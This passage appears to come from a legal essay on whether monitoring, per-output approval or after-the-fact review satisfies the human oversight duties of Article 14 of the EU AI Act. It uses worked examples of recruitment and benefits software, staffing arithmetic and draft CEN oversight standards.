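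Researchers could compare the three forms of oversight directly by having three groups of recruiters oversee recruitment software that proposes the same 1,900 rejections, 40 of them mistaken. The first group would have to confirm each rejection. The second could cancel any of them within 24 hours, after which the rest would go out. The third would see only overall rejection rates and could halt the software. The researchers would count the mistaken rejections that reached applicants, the correct ones that recruiters reversed, and the hours each group worked.

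The test would have to run for weeks, because attention on the first morning is a poor guide to attention in the second month. The mistakes would also have to be rare. If a third of the rejections were wrong, recruiters would quickly learn to distrust the software, and all three groups would probably look more vigilant than they would be at work.

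## Whether monitoring a running system is enough

The available experiments don't show whether people stop more mistakes by approving outputs or by monitoring a system. For now, the question therefore turns on what Article 14 requires, and the answer depends on what the person who monitors can do and when. Suppose recruitment software sends rejections without waiting for anyone's approval. The recruiter's job could take three forms:

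- She monitors without power to intervene. She sees every rejection and the daily rejection rate, but can only report problems to the software company.
- She monitors with power to intervene before effects occur. Each rejection waits 24 hours, during which she can change or cancel it, and she can halt the software at any moment.
- She reviews decisions after their effects occur. Rejections go out at once, and the next morning she reads the log and can withdraw any that she considers wrong.

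Measured against the duties to enable override and interruption, the three come out very differently:

| Arrangement | Can she override or reverse an output? | Can she interrupt the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring without power to intervene | No | No |
| Monitoring with power to intervene before effects occur | Yes, if she has enough time | Yes |
| Review after effects occur | She can only reverse it | Only if she also has a stop function, and only for later outputs |

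### Watching without power to intervene

The argument that watching alone breaches Article 14 is short:

1. The provider must enable overseers to override outputs and to interrupt the system.
2. A person who can only watch can do neither.
3. So a system that people can only watch doesn't comply.

The second premise looks true by definition for one person, but paragraph 4 refers to "natural persons" in the plural. An employer could have a junior recruiter watch the screen and a senior colleague cancel rejections or stop the software. Together they would have the required abilities, even though one only watches.

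This doesn't help a provider whose software has no cancel or stop function, because nobody at the employer has the abilities. The provider can't rely on its own engineers either, because paragraph 4 concerns the people assigned to oversight, and under Article 26 the deployer assigns them. An employer could perhaps appoint one of the software company's engineers by contract, but the engineer would need the authority to act and would have to be available while the software runs.

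#### Whether a provider can leave an ability out

The first premise is easier to dispute. Paragraph 4 requires the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider could argue that a screen and a helpdesk number are proportionate for recruitment software, because a wrong rejection doesn't injure anyone.

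The wording gives this provider some support. The qualifier also applies to the override and the stop, and it would have little effect if a provider could never leave anything out. Sterz and colleagues read it the same way.

But "commensurate" can raise the requirement as well as lower it. Software that sends rejections by itself has more autonomy than software that only ranks applicants, and under paragraph 3 greater autonomy is a reason for stronger oversight. The provider's argument is based only on how bad a single mistake is.

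Paragraph 1 is an even bigger obstacle because it requires, without qualification, that people can effectively oversee the system. The word "appropriate" in that paragraph describes only the interface tools. Even if a provider convinces an authority that one item on the list is disproportionate, it still has to satisfy paragraph 1. A recruiter who can't cancel, reverse or stop anything lacks the causal power that effective oversight requires.

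The purpose of oversight is another reason to think monitoring alone is not enough. Article 14(2) requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks, and monitoring reduces a risk only if somebody acts on what it reveals.

The most convincing reading is that proportionality decides how elaborate an ability must be and can sometimes remove one, but can't remove every means of intervening at once. Three invented cases show how this would work:

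- A tool suggests marks for exam essays, and a teacher enters the final marks by hand. A function to reverse the tool's output would add nothing, since the suggestion changes no record. The provider can leave it out.
- A company says that a function to cancel rejections would cost it €40,000. It has 200 customers, so the cost is €200 for each. That is hard to call disproportionate when applicants may lose the chance of a job.
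- An AI safety component shuts off a gas boiler when it detects a leak. An override that kept the gas flowing could cause an explosion, so the provider may well leave it out. The owner can still take the boiler out of service.

A provider could justify monitoring alone only if cancelling or reversing a high-risk system's outputs, stopping the system and declining to use it were all useless, dangerous or prohibitively expensive. Such a system is difficult to imagine, because at least one of these steps will normally reduce any harm its outputs could cause. An Annex III system whose outputs can't harm people may qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), in which case Article 14 doesn't apply.

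No court has ruled on whether monitoring alone is enough, but a provider that supplies only a dashboard would be taking a considerable legal risk. It would also save little money, because cancel and stop functions are seldom the expensive parts of such a product.

### Watching with power to intervene in time

A recruiter who has 24 hours to cancel a rejection can override it, and with a stop button she can interrupt the software. If she can notice a fault, decide and act before the rejections go out, the software satisfies the wording of the duties to allow override and interruption. People disagree about whether this is the kind of oversight the law is meant to produce, a second-best solution, or one of several acceptable choices.

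#### Oversight as on-the-loop by definition

Baum and Laux argue that legal oversight is on-the-loop by nature. On their account, to oversee a process is to supervise it, monitor it and intervene when necessary. The overseer is outside the process, which would run without her, so her role as overseer never makes her a necessary link in the decisions she oversees.

Baum and Laux define an overseer more strictly than a person on the loop. An overseer must be systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene, and the role must serve to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define, because there is no agreed measure of when a system is safe enough.

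If they are right, Article 14 requires monitoring with the power to intervene, and having to click "confirm" for every rejection doesn't by itself make a recruiter an overseer. Parts of the Act fit this reading well. Only a running system needs a stop button, and recital 73 expects overseers to decide *whether* to intervene, a choice that someone whose approval is mandatory doesn't have in the same sense. Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica likewise read the Article's interface tools as a means of real-time control.

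Other parts of Article 14 fit Baum and Laux's definition of oversight less well. An overseer can *disregard* an output only if it has not yet taken effect, and item (b) mentions systems that advise human decision-makers. Baum and Laux can reply that such a person has two roles, one inside the process and one outside it. But the Commission, which drafted the Act, listed validating each output before it takes effect as a form of oversight in its 2020 White Paper, so it evidently used the word more broadly than they do.

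Baum and Laux also say they aren't trying to explain the Act's own terms. Their conclusion follows from their definition of oversight, and a court with a broader definition wouldn't have to accept it. The more modest point that the idea of oversight doesn't require approval of each output still holds, so a provider that chooses monitoring isn't choosing a weaker form of oversight.

Under Baum and Laux's definition, an employer must also prepare the overseer for the task and put her in a position to do it. Suppose the recruiter has 24 hours to cancel rejections but no time set aside to read them and a full day of interviews. She is on the loop because she could intervene, but she isn't an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense because her employer has done neither.

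#### One person in both roles

Many employers will want the recruiter who confirms rejections to be the overseer as well. Baum and Laux see no logical obstacle to this, but they warn of a loss of critical distance, conflicts between the two roles, and conflicts of interest.

The conflict is clearest when the recruiter is partly at fault. If she has confirmed 300 rejections of qualified applicants because she trusted the ranking, the overseer ought to raise the alarm about her. If she is also the overseer, she has to report her own mistakes, perhaps to the manager who praised her for working fast.

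*Judges-in-the-loop?* examines a setting where the roles are particularly hard to separate. Courts that use high-risk decision support systems may assign oversight to the judges who use them. These judges review every output and choose whether to follow it, and they are also the ones who should notice if they come to rely on the software too much. Yet a court can hardly appoint a second person to correct them case by case without endangering judicial independence.

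Baum and Laux's main remedy is to spread oversight over three layers. One person oversees individual decisions as they happen, another examines patterns across many decisions, and another verifies that the organisation follows legal and internal rules. In the court, the judge would remain responsible for each case. Without intervening in pending decisions, an analyst could compare the software's assessments with the judgments in several hundred closed cases, and an auditor could check whether judges received their required training.

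Overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, which is a reason not to rely on the front line alone (Laux, 2023, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*). But extra layers of oversight cost money, and a company with a single personnel officer can't fill three posts. It could have an outside auditor examine its records once or twice a year. Baum and Laux accept that their remedies reduce the tension but don't remove it.

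Articles 14 and 26 don't forbid one person to hold both roles, but under them an employer can't treat the recruiter's signature under each rejection as proof of oversight. This affects the comparison with monitoring, because an organisation that pays for approval of every output may still have to pay for someone to oversee the process.

#### The case for approving every output

The opposite view is that high-risk uses normally need a person to approve each output, as AESIA advises. One clear advantage of approval is that nothing harmful goes out while the overseer is ill or distracted. But Article 14 expressly requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, so supporters of this view have to argue from the law's purpose rather than its wording.

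The aim of oversight under Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Human approval of decisions is a means to that aim, so monitoring is acceptable if it reduces the risk sufficiently. Those who say approval is required would have a good argument if Article 14 instead existed to ensure that people, rather than machines, decide about other people. The 2019 guidelines did group oversight with human agency.

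A supporter of human approval could answer that human dignity is itself a fundamental right, as the annotations on artificialintelligenceact.eu note, and that a decision no person has considered violates it. Many people would agree in the case of a prison sentence, but the argument fails as a general rule. EU data protection law allows some fully automated decisions with serious effects if safeguards exist, which it couldn't do if every such decision violated human dignity.

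Having a person approve each decision is also expensive. Suppose a national benefits agency's software decides 10,000 applications a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. The reviews take about 333 hours a day, so the agency needs 48 reviewers on duty if each works seven hours. If the software runs every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, the agency has to employ about 80 people.

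The agency might be tempted to cut the review time to 15 seconds per application instead. The same applications would then take 42 hours in total, and six reviewers would be enough. Or it could hold all 10,000 decisions for a day, have three reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 500 most doubtful ones, and let the rest go out unless somebody objects.

To compare the results, assume that 100 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong and that the selection includes 80 of them. Assume also that a reviewer recognises 70% of the mistakes she sees in two minutes, but only 30% in 15 seconds:

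| Arrangement | Decisions read | Reviewers on duty | Mistakes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, two minutes each | 10,000 | 48 | 70 |
| Approval, 15 seconds each | 10,000 | 6 | 30 |
| Monitoring, 500 selected for two minutes each | 500 | 3 | 56 |

Compared with monitoring, careful approval stops 14 more mistakes a day but needs 45 more reviewers, while hurried approval stops 26 fewer with twice the staff. These figures are invented, and different ones could change the ranking. If the selection included only 40 of the 100 mistakes, monitoring would stop 28, slightly fewer than hurried approval. The figure for careful approval is probably too high as well, since experiments suggest that attention drops after many approvals. Expertise does not remove the problem. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, and automation bias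 accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Whether 14 mistakes a day justify 45 more reviewers depends on how much harm each mistake does. They probably do if each one leaves a patient without urgent treatment, but probably not if each one delays a small payment by a week. Proportionality lets an agency consider cost when choosing between arrangements that both work, but it can't make an ineffective arrangement acceptable. If only careful approval would protect people well enough and the agency can't pay for it, the agency has to automate fewer decisions.

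Management can't freely set the time for each review, either. In its TechDispatch paper on oversight, the EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers appropriate and sufficient time, and that advice applies to both arrangements. Three reviewers with 15 seconds for each of the 500 selected decisions would be no better prepared than their hurried colleagues.

#### Article 14 as neutral between the models

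Article 14 can also be read as neutral between approval and monitoring. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* comes close to this reading, because it treats the Article as requiring that a person be able to override, not that one be present. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, analysed the Commission's proposal by asking who must oversee what, and when. An organisation can answer these questions whether a recruiter approves rejections or monitors them, so the questions alone favour neither model.

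The reading that fits the text best is that Article 14 is neutral about which form of oversight to use. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't specify where in the process they must act, and paragraph 3 makes the oversight measures depend on the individual system. This reading also explains why the Article can cover both a tool that advises a judge and a controller that acts by itself.

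Article 14 names no oversight model, but it still limits the provider's choice. Monitoring without the power to intervene doesn't satisfy it, and remote biometric identification normally needs confirmation by two people. The choice also depends on the system's risks. If overseers can't react before serious harm occurs, monitoring with a veto isn't enough, and the provider has to add an approval step or limit what the system may do.

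For the recruitment software with its 24-hour delay, monitoring can therefore be enough. The provider should be able to show that recruiters with a realistic workload stop planted mistakes within the 24 hours. A checklist wouldn't show this. Langer and colleagues give the example of an item confirming that someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust the system too much, which an employer could tick for a recruiter who never opens the queue.

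### Review after effects occur

When rejections go out immediately, the only correction the recruiter can still make under item (d) is to reverse them, so the recruiter must at least be able to withdraw individual rejections the next morning.

Reading a log doesn't interrupt the system, so the provider must also supply a stop function. Item (e) doesn't specify how often anyone must look for faults, so a provider could claim that a stop button satisfies it even if days pass before anyone considers pressing it. That might be right on the wording of item (e) alone, but it would be hard to reconcile with the duty in paragraph 1 to make effective oversight possible while the system is in use.

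The interval between reviews largely determines how many people a fault can harm. Suppose an update to the benefits agency's software makes 5% of its 10,000 daily decisions wrong. Up to 500 people would receive a wrong decision before a daily review could catch the fault, and up to 3,500 before a weekly one. A daily review may be proportionate if the agency can repay everyone within two days and nobody suffers in the meantime. But even the most frequent reviews come too late for the first people affected if some of the effects are irreversible.

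Review after a system's output has taken effect can therefore satisfy the duty to enable reversal only where a correction repairs most of the harm. Its advantage over live monitoring is that the reviewer has time to compare cases and may know how some of them turned out. For most high-risk systems, it will work better as an addition to earlier intervention than as a replacement for it.

Whether monitoring is enough also depends on good records. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, posted on the Commission's Futurium forum in 2026, Phiri asked whether organisations can show what their oversight looked like, and not merely that it took place. A log entry such as "reviewed, 9:14" doesn't help much, because an authority would want to know which decisions the reviewer opened, what information she saw and what she changed.

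The May 2026 text of CEN's draft European standard *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 1, requires systems to be able to record events automatically, partly so that deployers can monitor their operation. Where harm may be irreversible, the organisation must keep the logs until it can identify and attribute the harm. The logs help to establish what went wrong and who is responsible, but they can't undo the harm.

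#### The draft standard on human oversight

A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Oversight was originally planned for Part 1, with logging and transparency, but had its own part by August 2026. AESIA's guide of December 2025 still placed it in Part 1, as did VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, a February 2026 expert article from a German engineering association. The article also predicted structured methods for turning the legal duties into engineering and governance measures.

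The German standards body sells the draft for €105.20 and upwards and publishes the table of contents free of charge. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review
- alert-triggered intervention
- continuous monitoring

All three sound like oversight of a system that runs by itself. Approval of each output isn't a separate category, although the part on remote biometric identification has a clause on technically preventing unreviewed outputs. This doesn't show that the drafters reject prior approval for other systems, since a clause with a different heading could require it.

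The heading "retrospective review measures" also leaves open when such review is enough. The clause might accept it as the only measure for some systems, restrict it to reversible effects, or require it alongside the other two categories. A benefits agency that planned to rely on a weekly review couldn't tell from the heading whether its plan would comply.

Another clause concerns the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". It may be the most important part of the document for an AI system that disconnects parts of an electricity grid within a second. The heading leaves open whether the clause would excuse the provider from enabling live intervention, require it to set strict limits in advance, or bar such a system from certain uses.

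The remaining headings show that the draft has clauses on the timeframe for a reaction, overload, and testing for automation bias. It also has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding, reversing, and moving to a safe state. Whether a provider may leave one of them out, and on what grounds, depends on the text below the headings.

#### The enquiry and what follows

DIN published the German edition of the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. By early December, neither DIN nor the European bodies appear to have announced a result. *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, an overview from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, lists the draft as still under development.

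The October deadline ended only the public comment period in Germany. Members of the European standards bodies also vote on a draft, and they had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the quality management standard, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country with an interest in the subject may also comment, even without belonging to the national body.

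Their comments may not change the first edition. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional, temporary procedure that skips the formal vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts working on immediately after publication. If this procedure covers the oversight draft, a trade union that objected in September 2026 to the clause on retrospective review might have to wait until the second edition for a change.

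On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards in general more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The concern is justified for Article 14, because the standard may settle in practice whether an agency can rely on after-the-fact review, and people who receive the agency's decisions have to pay to read the draft.

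CEN plans to publish the logging part of the standard on 30 May 2027. If the oversight part came out at about the same time, providers of Annex III systems would have roughly six months to adapt before the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027. A provider that waits for the standard before building a delay or a cancel function may not have enough time to test it.

Publishing the standard wouldn't be enough to create a presumption of conformity, because a reference to it would first have to appear in the Official Journal. Even then, the standard couldn't amend the Act. If it accepted retrospective review alone for irreversible effects, an authority could still find that a system designed that way breaches Article 14.
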